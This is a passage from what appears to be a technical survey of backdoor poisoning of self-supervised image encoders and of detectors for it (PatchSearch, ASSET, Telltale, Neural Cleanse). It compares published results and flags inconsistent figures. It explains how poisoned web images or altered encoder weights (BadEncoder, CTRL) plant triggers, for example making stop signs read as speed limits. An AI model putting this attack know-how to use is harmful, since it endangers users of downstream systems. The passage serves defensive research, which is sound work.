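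The classifier still inherited the backdoor. With BYOL as the pretraining method, it labelled 966 of the 4,950 test images of other things, about a fifth, as Rottweilers when the square was added, compared with 32 for an encoder trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images was 62.5%, slightly higher than the clean encoder's 60.0%, so it would not have revealed the backdoor.

Saha and colleagues suggest that detecting the square is an easy way for the encoder to match the two copies of an image and so reduce the loss, because the square looks almost the same in both. Since the square appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. The attack failed when the square was visible in only one copy. This result didn't support another explanation they considered, in which the loss pulls together a copy containing the square and a copy showing only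 the dog.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, express a similar idea in symbols. Let g be the encoder, x an image of the target class, r the trigger and T(x) the image with the trigger added. They assume that the encoder roughly mixes the two embeddings, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

g(T(x)) = (1 − α) g(x) + α g(r)

Contrastive training increases the similarity between two altered copies of T(x). With a prime marking the second copy, that similarity is

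(1 − α)² g(x)·g(x′) + α² g(r)·g(r′) + α(1 − α) [g(x)·g(r′) + g(r)·g(x′)]

The first two terms match the image with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term grows when the trigger's embedding points in the same direction as the image's, so training moves the trigger's embedding towards the target class. The road authority then fits its head to clean photographs, and the head learns which region of the embedding space means "speed limit". A stop sign with the trigger is embedded in that region. The head could not learn otherwise, because none of its training images contained the trigger.

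In supervised training, the label links the trigger to the target class, so the embeddings of poisoned and clean samples can stay apart. Without labels, the attack works only if these embeddings come together, which explains much of the defender's difficulty. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of triggered images' nearest neighbours that came from the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, the share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, but at higher trigger strengths. In a supervised model, the success rate rose to around 100% and stayed there.

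Masked autoencoders can also be backdoored, even though their loss doesn't pull copies of an image together. Pan and colleagues tested them against CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 15.9% of the time with a masked autoencoder, compared with 39.7% and 56.3% with the contrastive methods BYOL and MoCo V3. On ImageNet-100, the masked autoencoder's rate was 30.7%, between MoCo V3's 23.6% and BYOL's 40.9%. Presumably a trigger that recurs in many images also helps the model restore missing pixels.

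### What the attacker controls

In both attacks, the attacker posts altered pictures online and hopes somebody's collection script will download them. The attacker doesn't control the training and needn't know the architecture or settings. CTRL's trigger, unlike the coloured square, is a faint change spread across the whole picture, so cropping doesn't remove it and people don't notice it.

With 1% of the whole set poisoned, CTRL reached an 85.3% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and 61.9% with BYOL. The rate of at least 99% in the paper's abstract requires a much stronger trigger at test time than the default. On ImageNet-100, CTRL's rates were between 20% and 39%. The patch attack's results vary even more. On ImageNet-100 it succeeded at most 10.2% of the time for Li and colleagues, who shrank the images, but 42.0% of the time with BYOL in a 2023 study described below. A defence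 that works against one laboratory's version of the attack may therefore have been tested against a fairly weak version.

### What the missing labels cost

Suppose a set of 10,000 traffic-sign images includes 1,000 of speed-limit signs, and 200 of those have a sticker. With labels, the defender can examine the speed-limit class separately. One image in five there is poisoned, and the sticker may be the biggest difference between the images. Without labels, the defender can only examine all 10,000 images together. The poisoned share drops to 2%, and the biggest differences are probably between round and triangular signs, or day and night. Spectral signatures would then give high scores to unusual kinds of sign. Activation clustering, which normally splits each class into two, would split the whole set into two.

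Anti-backdoor learning flags images whose labels the model learns quickly. An unlabelled image has only the self-supervised loss, which in contrastive training measures how well the encoder matches altered copies of the same image. That loss may be low because the image contains a trigger, or because it shows a bright red barn unlike anything else in the set.

Confusion training can't run on unlabelled data because it compares each image's given label with the model's prediction.

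Pan and colleagues adapted five of the older methods as follows:

- For spectral signatures and SPECTRE, they took the embeddings from a self-supervised encoder instead of one trained with labels.
- For Beatrix and activation clustering, they processed all the images together rather than class by class.
- For anti-backdoor learning, they replaced the classification loss with the loss of the self-supervised method.

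They left out confusion training and STRIP because both depend on labels, although a summary table in the same paper marks STRIP as adaptable.

### Five adapted detectors against three attacks

In their 2023 test, Pan and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR for 600 epochs and then fitted a linear head. The three attacks were a checkerboard patch, the coloured square patch from the Rottweiler experiment, and CTRL. The table gives detection rates in per cent, followed by the average false alarm rate and CTRL's success rate after the defender removed the flagged images and retrained.

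| Method | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL | Average | Average false alarm rate | CTRL success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 81.3 |
| SPECTRE | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 81.4 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 5.8 | 6.2 | 20.2 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
| Activation clustering | 6.7 | 9.9 | 36.8 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 36.5 |
| Beatrix | 0.9 | 2.8 | 73.4 | 25.7 | 6.1 | 16.8 |

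Apart from ASSET, the detector that the paper introduces, Beatrix has the best average detection rate, but nearly all of that average comes from the CTRL attack. Against the two patch attacks, Beatrix found under 3% of the poisoned images. ASSET found over 90% in each case.

On the patch attacks, all five older methods did worse than picking images at random. Spectral signatures flagged about 3,750 of the 50,000 images and caught two of the poisoned ones, while a random selection of that size would have caught nearly 190. This is probably because the flagged images come from whichever categories lie at the edge of the whole collection, while the poisoned images are all in a single category that lies elsewhere.

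Some of the paper's figures conflict. Several tables list the poison ratio for the patch attacks as 0.5%, and another lists it as 5%. The appendix describes the ratio as half of the target class, which in CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or 5% of the whole set. The 5% figure must be right, because the lowest detection rate, 0.08%, equals two images out of 2,500 but would be a fraction of one image out of 250, which is 0.5% of the set. On ImageNet-100, half a class is 0.5% of the set, which may be where the smaller number came from. The success rate of CTRL without a defence appears as both 81.4% and 61.4%. The higher figure fits better, since the two filters that removed almost no poison left the rate at 81.3% and 81.4%. The paper also lists the average for SPECTRE as 0.64%, but the three rates average 1.1%.

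The patch attacks also barely worked, which is a bigger problem with the test. Without a defence, the checkerboard and the coloured square sent 404 and 435 test images to the target class. An encoder trained on clean data sent 79 there, so the patches had some effect, but their success rates were only about 9% and 10%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's responses to poisoned and clean images then differ too little for easy detection. The 25.7% average therefore combines one working attack with two that mostly failed, and is weak evidence of how Beatrix would do against a patch attack that succeeds. On the same dataset, Li and colleagues got success rates of 33% to 53% with a patch, even though they poisoned a smaller share of the images.

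Li and colleagues also separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the trigger. They used SCAn, a detector that learns how the embeddings of clean images normally vary and then looks for statistical anomalies. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, SCAn caught 97% of inputs with a patch trigger in a supervised model, 63% with a CTRL-style trigger in a supervised model, and 28% with CTRL in a self-supervised model. The faint CTRL trigger therefore accounts for part of the drop, and pretraining without labels for another large part. Allowing SCAn to flag 2% of clean images did not raise the 28% detection rate.

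Activation clustering still failed to pick out the target class when it was given the true labels, which a real defender wouldn't have, so labelling the pretraining set would not have made the method work. However, the 73.4% for Beatrix shows that the embeddings are not completely mixed. Beatrix checks which features are active together, and that pattern apparently still differs when the embeddings lie close to each other.

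### PatchSearch: finding the patch without labels or trusted data

In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) designed a detector, PatchSearch, for unlabelled images. The defender also has no clean reference set and doesn't know the trigger or the target category. PatchSearch relies on patch triggers having a large influence on the model's output even though they cover only about 5% of an image. If the defender cuts out the patch and pastes it onto other images, those images should move to the same place in the embedding space.

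1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means. The clusters stand in for the missing classes.
2. Take an image and use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a prediction, to find the small square that does most to place the image in its cluster.
3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other images and count how many switch to the first image's cluster. The count is the image's poison score.
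4. Score two images from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. Poisoned images tend to fall into the same few clusters, so the search has to score only about 6% of the dataset.
5. Take the 20 patches with the highest scores, paste them onto training images, and train a small classifier to tell the altered images from the originals.
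6. Run this classifier on the whole dataset, remove everything it flags, and train the final encoder on the rest.

In the road authority's collection, pasting the yellow sticker onto images of stop signs, trees and parked cars would move them all into the speed-limit cluster, so the sticker would get a very high score. A square cut from an ordinary speed-limit sign might move a few images. The images used for pasting don't have to be clean, so the method needs no trusted data.

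On ImageNet-100, with BYOL and 0.5% of the whole set poisoned, 99.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. The final classifier then found 98.0% of all the poisoned images. It removed about 1,115 images, and roughly four in ten of these were clean, which is less than 0.4% of all the clean images. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 66.4%. With a larger encoder, a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%.

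PatchSearch works badly when the attack is weak. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, the attack succeeded 14.2% of the time, and PatchSearch couldn't find the poison reliably. Tejankar and colleagues instead searched with the vision transformer, which learned the backdoor more strongly, and then trained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data. A defender can therefore search with an encoder that is easy to attack, even if it plans to deploy a different one. The adapted detectors in the 2023 comparison didn't have this advantage on the patch attacks, because their encoder had hardly learned the backdoor.

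Tejankar and colleagues also tested pasting random pieces of other photographs into each training image, which doesn't involve searching for poison and seems to make the encoder rely on the whole picture instead of one small region. With the vision transformer, this alone reduced the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Anyone pretraining on scraped pictures might want the extra accuracy even if poisoning weren't a concern. Pasting black boxes or random noise gave almost no protection. The two defences together reduced the success rate to 0.4%, the same as for clean images.

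The defence that Saha and colleagues had proposed needs clean data. It trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean unlabelled images, a technique called distillation. The new encoder never sees the trigger, so it should not learn it. In one setting, the undefended model misclassified 1,683 triggered test images. Distillation on clean data equal to a quarter of the training set reduced that number to 38, but clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, accuracy fell to 32.1%. PatchSearch used no clean data, left 50 errors and kept accuracy at 49.4%.

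PatchSearch also has drawbacks. On a dataset without poison, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, several times as many as on a poisoned one. The search always returns some 20 top-ranked patches, even if none of them is a trigger, and the classifier in step 5 then learns to recognise something harmless. Accuracy fell only slightly. The defender also has to guess the patch size, but can try several and keep the one that gives the widest spread of scores relative to their mean. In the tests, this method picked the best size each time.

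PatchSearch's main limitation is that it only handles trigger patches smaller than the objects in the picture. CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image, so no small square contains it and PatchSearch should find little. An authority that needs to defend against both kinds of attack can't rely on PatchSearch alone.

### Later work on filtering unlabelled images

Surprisingly little work has followed up on PatchSearch. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) still cites it as the work on removing poisoned samples from self-supervised pretraining data. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attack models that sort unlabelled images into groups, and test distillation with a little clean unlabelled data as a defence. Distillation restores much of the model's performance but doesn't remove the backdoor completely.

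Other recent defences address related problems. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) filters images paired with captions, and *DEFUSE* (2026) checks inputs to a trained encoder without searching its training data.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, check images before pretraining. They compute embeddings with ImageBind, a public pretrained model, and train an ordinary classifier on them to separate poisoned images from clean ones. This saves the compute needed to train an encoder on the suspect data first. But the classifier has to learn from examples of the attacks, and the defender won't have examples of a new trigger. Gupta and Passerone describe the three manipulations in their tests as adversarial attacks, a broader term than backdoors, so the results don't establish that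 the detector would find a backdoor trigger.

### Who has poisoned pictures and clean labels?

In this setting, the three-case scheme assumes that the labelled fine-tuning set is clean. Saha and colleagues had to ensure this in their experiments by excluding the images they had poisoned, because the poisoned images and the labelled set came from the same benchmark.

A road authority might not do the same. Suppose it has a million camera images, of which 5,000 show speed-limit signs with a sticker, and it picks 10,000 at random for people to label. About 50 of those will have the sticker, and people will correctly label them all as speed limits. The attacker has then poisoned the fine-tuning data without knowing it exists. Someone who looks at 10,000 images may well notice a visible sticker, but they won't be able to see a trigger like CTRL's.

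Even clean labels don't remove the backdoor. In tests by Tejankar and colleagues, fine-tuning the whole encoder on them, instead of only the head, cut the patch attack's success rate from 34.5% to about 14%. CTRL's success rate fell less, from 86.3% to 71.7%, in one of the comparisons by Li and colleagues.

The main ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10 experiments also weaken the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the later task, because that task has the same classes as the pretraining data. The attacker's target is therefore always one of the classes that the victim cares about. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by pretraining on CIFAR-100 and fitting the classifier to CIFAR-10, and the trigger still cut accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. When the new task lacked the target class, the classifier tended to assign images to similar classes, such as "bus" or "train" in place of "truck". An attacker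 who can't predict the task can therefore still cause errors, but has less control over which ones.

An attacker who does know the task can do much more. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned pictures of one dish to the ImageNet-100 pretraining set and then fitted a classifier to Food101, a benchmark of 101 kinds of food. The trigger made the classifier assign 3,127 of the 5,000 test images of other dishes to the target class, compared with 28 for a clean encoder. PatchSearch reduced the number to 32. An attacker can easily guess that a road authority will want to recognise road signs, so keeping the later task secret gives the authority almost no protection.

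These attackers are limited by the amount of poison they need. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) points out that earlier attacks poison a large share of the target category, often half, and that an attacker who has only unlabelled pictures can't easily collect that many from one category. The paper therefore proposes attacks that need no labels. Large training sets are another obstacle. Poisoning 0.5% of the 142 million pictures used to train DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, would take 710,000 poisoned pictures. An attack on a rare category, such as one unusual road sign, might need far fewer, but the benchmark results don't show whether a few hundred would still have an effect in a training set that large.

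People who build unlabelled pretraining sets don't inspect them by hand. SEER, for example, is an encoder trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and Saha and colleagues are sure that nobody looked through them all. At one second per picture, that would take one person about 32 years without a break. Gupta and Passerone describe how DINOv2's developers started from 1.2 billion web images and automatically kept those that resembled a trusted collection. This removes many unwanted images, but a picture of a Rottweiler with a small square trigger in the corner could pass the filter because it still looks very much like a clean picture of a Rottweiler.

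The defender in this setting needs the whole pretraining set, enough computing power to train on it more than once, and a labelled set from a separate, trusted source. A company that scrapes the web for pretraining and labels photographs from its own cameras would qualify. But often one organisation pretrains the encoder and many others fine-tune it. The developer can search the pretraining images but may not know how customers will use the encoder, and the customers, who can vouch for their own labels, have no access to those images.

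## Can one detection method work in all three settings?

Most detectors depend on something that only some defenders have. Confusion training, for instance, needs labels, and PatchSearch needs a trigger small enough to cut out of the picture. Pan and colleagues designed ASSET (Active Separation via Offset) to search all three kinds of dataset: a labelled training set, an unlabelled pretraining set, and the fine-tuning set for a downloaded model. The defender needs the suspect data, a small clean reference set without labels, and enough computing power to train an extra network, called the detector. The detector learns to give different outputs for poisoned and clean images. The defender removes the images it flags as poisoned, discards the detector, and trains the real classifier on the rest.

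### Making the clean images cancel out

Suppose the road authority has 10,000 suspect images, 200 of them with stickers, and 1,000 clean reference photographs. ASSET chooses a loss and repeats two steps:

1. Take a small batch of reference images and adjust the detector to lower their loss.
2. Take a small batch of suspect images and adjust the detector to raise the same loss.

Genuine stop signs look much the same in both sets, so lowering the loss on the reference signs also lowers it on the genuine signs in the suspect set. The next step raises it again, and the two effects roughly cancel. No reference image has a sticker, so lowering the reference loss does much less to lower the loss on the stickered images, and their loss keeps rising. After enough rounds, a high loss suggests that an image is poisoned.

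In symbols, ASSET looks for detector parameters θ that minimise

(average of L(f(x | θ)) over the reference set) − (average of L(f(x | θ)) over the suspect set)

Pan and colleagues alternate between optimising the two parts because optimising both at once was unstable. They found that alternating works in practice but leave a theoretical explanation to later work.

The loss L has to work on images without labels. ASSET uses the variance of the logits, which are the raw scores a classifier gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. For k classes with logits z₁, …, zₖ and mean z̄, the loss is

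L_var = (1/k) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

The loss is zero when all the logits are equal and grows as the detector favours some classes over others. It doesn't depend on which class is correct, so the formula contains no label.

The following example uses invented logits for a detector with three outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, both images start with the same logits, the two steps cancel exactly for the genuine sign, and the reference step has no effect on the sign with a sticker.

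| Stage | Genuine stop sign | Variance | Stop sign with sticker | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| After lowering the loss on reference images | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.17 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| After raising the loss on suspect images | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (3, 1, −1) | 2.67 |
| After five such rounds | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (7, 1, −5) | 24 |

In the first row, the mean is 1, so the variance is (1² + 0² + (−1)²)/3 = 0.67. In the last row, which is the sign with a sticker, the variance is (6² + 0² + (−6)²)/3 = 24. A real detector separates the images less neatly. A stop sign with a sticker is still mostly a stop sign, so the reference step lowers its loss somewhat too.

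The detector's number of outputs doesn't have to match the number of real classes, which helps a defender who doesn't yet know what the encoder will be used for. Pan and colleagues tried detectors with 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 outputs on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images poisoned with CTRL, the attack that spreads a faint trigger over the whole picture. The detection rate stayed between 92.6% and 97.4%, but the false alarm rate rose to 2.8% with 1,000 outputs.

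When the suspect data have labels, ASSET raises the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, because this separates the images faster. It still uses the variance on the reference images, even if they have labels, because a small random batch may lack some classes and the variance is less sensitive to that than cross-entropy.

### Concentrating the poison

This simple version works badly when poison is rare. If 2% of the road authority's images have stickers, a batch of 100 contains about two stickered images. The raising step increases the average loss of the batch, which depends mostly on the other 98 images.

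If a backdoor takes many epochs to learn, the detector has to train for so long that it memorises individual images. Its loss is then low on every reference image and high on every suspect image, whether poisoned or not.

Both problems would disappear if the raising step used only poisoned images. The defender has no such collection, so ASSET approximates one with an inner loop. It needs an ordinary model that the defender has already trained on the suspect data, backdoor included. For each batch, the inner loop works as follows:

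1. Pass the suspect images and a batch of reference images through the ordinary model.
2. Train a small network on the resulting outputs to answer 0 for reference images and 1 for suspect images.
3. Pick out the suspect images with unusually high answers.
4. Use only those images in the raising step.

Genuine signs appear in both batches, so the small network is trained on contradictory labels for them and its outputs stay uncertain. Signs with stickers appear only in the suspect batch, so the network's outputs for them move close to 1. The network has two layers and 128 hidden units, which makes it harder for it to memorise the images. It can be this small because the ordinary model has already extracted the features.

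One batch may contain no poisoned images and the next may contain five, so the inner loop can't pick a fixed number. Instead, it uses a statistic called adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far each output lies from the rest of its batch, and keeps the images that score above a set value. Most of the selected images must be poisoned, or the clean ones will dominate the raising step again. The selection can miss some poisoned images, because the finished detector will check the whole dataset.

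The inner loop makes a large difference at low poison ratios. With BadNets patches on 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, the simple version flagged 39.0% of the poisoned images and 37.3% of the clean ones, hardly better than choosing at random. Adding the inner loop raised the detection rate to 99.5%. The paper gives the false alarm rate for this test as 5.24% in one table and 0.55% in four others, so the higher figure is probably an error. At a poison ratio of 20%, the simple version alone found 96.6% of the poisoned images.

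### Choosing where to cut

The finished detector gives every suspect image a loss, but the defender doesn't know how many images to remove. When few images are poisoned, the defender can't find this number by fitting two bell curves to the losses, one for clean images and one for poisoned images, because both curves tend to fit the clean images.

ASSET instead sets aside the half of the images with the highest losses and fits one bell curve to the rest, which should all be clean if at most half the dataset is poisoned. It then flags every image in the full dataset whose loss is so high that its probability density under that curve is below one millionth. Unlike spectral signatures, ASSET doesn't need an estimate of the poison ratio.

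On CIFAR-10, training the ordinary model took 30 minutes on one graphics card, and running ASSET took another 30. Spectral signatures require the same initial training but add only about a minute, while confusion training takes 105 minutes in total. ASSET's one-hour total matters little to someone who is training from scratch anyway, but it is a bigger problem for a user who downloaded an encoder because their hardware can't train a full network.

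### Results in the three settings

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 in all three settings, with 1,000 reference images in each. The table gives averages in per cent, except that the attack success rates in the self-supervised row are for CTRL alone.

| Setting | Number of attacks | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after filtering | Best average detection rate of an older method |
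|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 7 | 95.8 | 1.5 | 94.3 | 2.7 | 83.5 (confusion training) |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 81.4 | 2.5 | 25.7 (Beatrix) |
| Transfer learning | 4 | 97.2 | 0.5 | 86.6 | 9.6 | 70.4 (SPECTRE) |

In the tests where models were trained from scratch, ASSET's lead in detection comes entirely from the clean-label attack Narcissus, where it found 23 of the 25 poisoned images and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. Without Narcissus, confusion training would have a higher average detection rate than ASSET (97.5% against 96.4%). ASSET would still be a reasonable choice because it would have a lower false alarm rate (1.7% against 5.0%).

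ASSET also works well across different amounts of poison. Pan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 25 to 25,000, using BadNets and Blended triggers, and ASSET never left more than 17 of them in the training set. With 25,000 BadNets images, the best competing method left 158. ASSET did worst on WaNet, which warps the whole image. It missed about 465 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 8.1% of the clean ones, but the attack success rate after filtering was still only 1.9%.

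ASSET's lead over older methods is widest on unlabelled data, although two of the three attacks there, the checkerboard and the coloured square, hardly worked. The older methods found almost none of these two patches, while ASSET found 91.5% and 96.0% of them. ASSET probably found them because its detector learns to react to anything the reference images lack, whether or not the encoder has learned a backdoor from it. After filtering, the two patches sent 100 and 87 test images to the target class, close to the 79 for an encoder trained on clean data. ASSET also worked with three other pretraining methods, including a masked autoencoder, with detection rates of at least 91% on CIFAR-10 and at least 88% on ImageNet-100.

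In transfer learning, the defender searches a labelled fine-tuning set, so all the older methods can run, but most work less well than they do on models trained from scratch. A pretrained model already has useful features, and Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images overlap more in its embeddings. They started from models pretrained on ImageNet and tested two attacks with full fine-tuning and two with head-only fine-tuning. ASSET detected at least 95% of the poisoned images in each test.

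The ASSET paper claims in its abstract that, in transfer learning, its average detection rate is 33.2 points above that of the best existing method. Its results table is a better guide and gives a smaller lead of 26.8 points, with 97.2% for ASSET and 70.4% for SPECTRE. The abstract's figure is close to ASSET's 33.4-point lead over confusion training, but SPECTRE did better than confusion training in this test.

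Even the smaller lead depends on the dataset. When Pan and colleagues repeated the test on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, confusion training averaged 94.0% and ASSET 96.8%. The average attack success rate after filtering was still higher for confusion training, at 27.6% against 6.5%, but a single attack accounts for most of that gap. ASSET also found every poisoned sentence in a small test on text, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%.

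An attacker who knew every detail of the defence cut the detection rate for BadNets to 60.6% and still had a 58.3% attack success rate after filtering. Making the model unlearn the flagged images reduced the success rate to 3.2%. An attacker who didn't know the network architectures never achieved a success rate above 8.6% after filtering.

### Clean datasets and partial backdoors

Gao and colleagues also ran ASSET on the clean copy of CIFAR-10 that they used to test Telltale and confusion training. ASSET flagged 37.0% of the images, or about 18,500, far more than either of the other methods. Gao and colleagues object that ASSET assumes the dataset is poisoned, when most datasets in practice are clean. At that rate, the company that buys images from many contributors would lose more than a third of a clean collection and might accuse honest people of sabotage.

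The result doesn't seem to come from a faulty copy of ASSET, because the same researchers got good results with it on Narcissus. It found 90.7% of the poisoned images with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, close to the original figures. But Narcissus poisons only 25 images, so if both results are right, removing those 25 from a set of 50,000 raises the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 37.0%, which is surprisingly abrupt.

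A possible explanation is that the inner loop finds outliers in almost any batch. If the data is poisoned, the outliers in different batches share a trigger, and the detector can learn to react to it. Without poison, the inner loop passes on whichever clean images look odd, and the detector raises the loss on a broad range of them. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they report the result for only one dataset. But a defender who only suspects poisoning should take the result seriously, since a long list of images flagged by ASSET may not mean that the data is poisoned.

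ASSET also did badly on a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one source class. The researchers poisoned 2% of the whole set and used another 4% as cover samples. ASSET found 73.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 37.5% of the rest. Confusion training found 96.8% and wrongly flagged 2.4%, and Telltale did slightly better.

The cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, can explain only a small part of those false alarms. They make up about 4% of the images that aren't poisoned, so even if ASSET had flagged all of them, about 33 of the 37.5 percentage points would still come from other images. The false alarm rate is almost the same as on the clean dataset, so the two failures may have a common cause.

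Telltale has also done well in transfer learning, in smaller tests and without any clean reference data. Gao and colleagues report a 99.5% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate on a fine-tuning set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5% of them poisoned. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model on ImageNet with a partial backdoor, and Telltale found 98.7% of the poisoned images. Their experiments don't include unlabelled pretraining data, where ASSET has its largest lead.

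### Why do two transfer-learning tests disagree?

The most serious challenge to ASSET's transfer-learning results comes from Zhang and colleagues. They tested it for a user whose hardware can train only the classification head, and it detected 32.2% of the BadNets images and 22.9% of the Blended images. A classifier trained on the filtered data still assigned 64.7% of BadNets inputs and 87.1% of Blended inputs to the target class, compared with 92.2% and 89.1% without any defence. The filtering therefore barely reduced the Blended attack's success rate.

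The original paper reports 99.2% detection for Blended, also with head-only fine-tuning. The BadNets results can't be compared as directly, because Pan and colleagues tested BadNets only with full fine-tuning. The table compares the two Blended tests, both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| | Pan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1.5% |
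| Attack success after filtering | 16.2% | 87.1% |
| Classification head | One layer | Three layers |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, weights from a public library | Unlabelled STL-10 images, with SimCLR |
| Fine-tuning set | About 4,500 images | 50,000 images |
| Poison ratio | 20% of the whole set | 20% of the target class, or 2.5% of the whole set |
| Clean reference images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate full network for detection | Yes | Apparently not |

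"Head-only" means different things in the two tests. In the 2023 paper, it describes the classifier the defender wants to use, which keeps the pretrained encoder frozen, but the defender still trains a separate full network as the detector to check the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that their user lacks the resources to train this extra network. They attribute ASSET's failure to the "narrow optimization space" of the head, which implies that they restricted the detector to the head too.

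Freezing the encoder would undermine the basic mechanism, because every image would keep the embedding it had before the search began. The detector could learn to react to a sticker only as far as the encoder already represents it, and it couldn't lower the loss on genuine signs without also affecting stickered signs with similar embeddings. A network trained in full can learn new features that separate the two.

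Confusion training provides some evidence for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran it once training the whole network and once training only the head, then examined the 40% of images with the lowest loss, which should contain the poisoned ones. When only the head was trained, many clean images remained in that group and were indistinguishable from the poisoned ones. This comparison isolates the effect of training only the head for confusion training, but not for ASSET.

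The poison ratio seems a less likely cause. The poisoned share of the whole set was eight times higher in the 2023 test than in the later one, but ASSET worked on models trained from scratch at ratios from 0.05% to 50%. However, it had a full detector in those tests, and a restricted one might well be more sensitive to the amount of poison. The absolute numbers differ little, with roughly 900 poisoned images in the 2023 test and 1,250 in the later one.

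Results for the older methods suggest that the restriction on the detector doesn't fully explain the differences between the 2023 and 2025 tests. Against Blended with head-only fine-tuning, STRIP found 67.1% of the poisoned images in the 2023 test and 6.0% in the 2025 test. Spectral signatures rose from 11.6% to 64.5%, and flagged more than a third of the clean images in both tests. Neither method trains a separate detector that a head-only rule could weaken, so other differences between the tests must have a large effect. These could include the pretraining data, the depth of the head, the poison ratio and the settings of each method.

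Neither paper varies any one of these factors for ASSET while holding the others fixed. The most useful missing experiment would repeat the 2025 test with a full detector and change nothing else. If detection returned to around 99%, the restriction would be the main cause of the drop. If it stayed near 23%, ASSET would have a problem with certain encoders or poison ratios that the original tests missed.

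Part of the 16.2% attack success rate in the 2023 test may be ordinary classification error. The 99.2% detection rate left only seven or eight poisoned images. The final classifier had a clean accuracy of just 74.8%, so it would assign some images to the target class by accident.

The 2023 results give a road authority that can train a full network good reason to try ASSET on a fine-tuning set. Preferably, the authority would first run ASSET on data known to be clean to count its false alarms. An authority that can train only the head can't run ASSET as designed, and the one published test of that situation went badly.

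## Can a downloaded pretrained model be checked without its pretraining data?

Pan and colleagues assumed the pretrained model was clean when they tested ASSET on fine-tuning sets. A road authority that downloads an encoder without its pretraining images can't be sure the encoder is clean and has no pretraining data to filter. It can only examine the encoder, check each image that the finished classifier receives, or compare the model with another one.

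Encoder poisoning is any attack that leaves a backdoor in a pretrained encoder. The attacker can plant it by poisoning the unlabelled pretraining images, as in the Rottweiler experiment, or by changing the encoder's parameters directly.

### BadEncoder: clean fine-tuning data, backdoored classifier

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, considered two attackers who change an encoder's parameters. One is a company that publishes its own backdoored encoder. The other adds a backdoor to somebody else's clean encoder and uploads the altered copy. Neither can see or alter the customer's fine-tuning data.

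The altered encoder gives any image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as an ordinary image of the target class. Other images keep roughly the same embeddings as before. A head trained on clean images then inherits the backdoor, as it does when the attacker poisons unlabelled images instead.

One test resembles the road authority's situation. Jia and colleagues pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10, added a backdoor triggered by a white square, and trained a classifier on GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic signs in 43 classes. The classifier labelled 98.6% of triggered images as priority signs, compared with 2.8% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 82.3%, slightly above the clean one's 81.8%. Across six combinations of pretraining data and later task, the attack succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images.

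The attack also worked on two published encoders, one that Google pretrained on ImageNet and CLIP's image encoder, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On traffic signs, the success rate was 98.9% with Google's encoder and 99.3% with CLIP's. Accuracy rose by about two points with Google's encoder and fell by 0.2 points with CLIP's.

A single encoder can contain backdoors that target several customers. When Jia and colleagues gave one encoder three triggers, each for a different task, every attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. Even a thorough test of the authority's own classifier therefore gives little evidence about whether the encoder is safe for other uses.

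### Scanning the finished classifier

The authority could fine-tune the encoder first and then scan the resulting classifier with an existing tool. The best known is Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method from 2019. For each class, it searches for the smallest trigger, made up of a mask and a pattern, that makes the classifier assign clean images to that class. A class that needs a much smaller trigger than the others may be the target of a backdoor.

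Neural Cleanse then measures how far each trigger size lies from the rest:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

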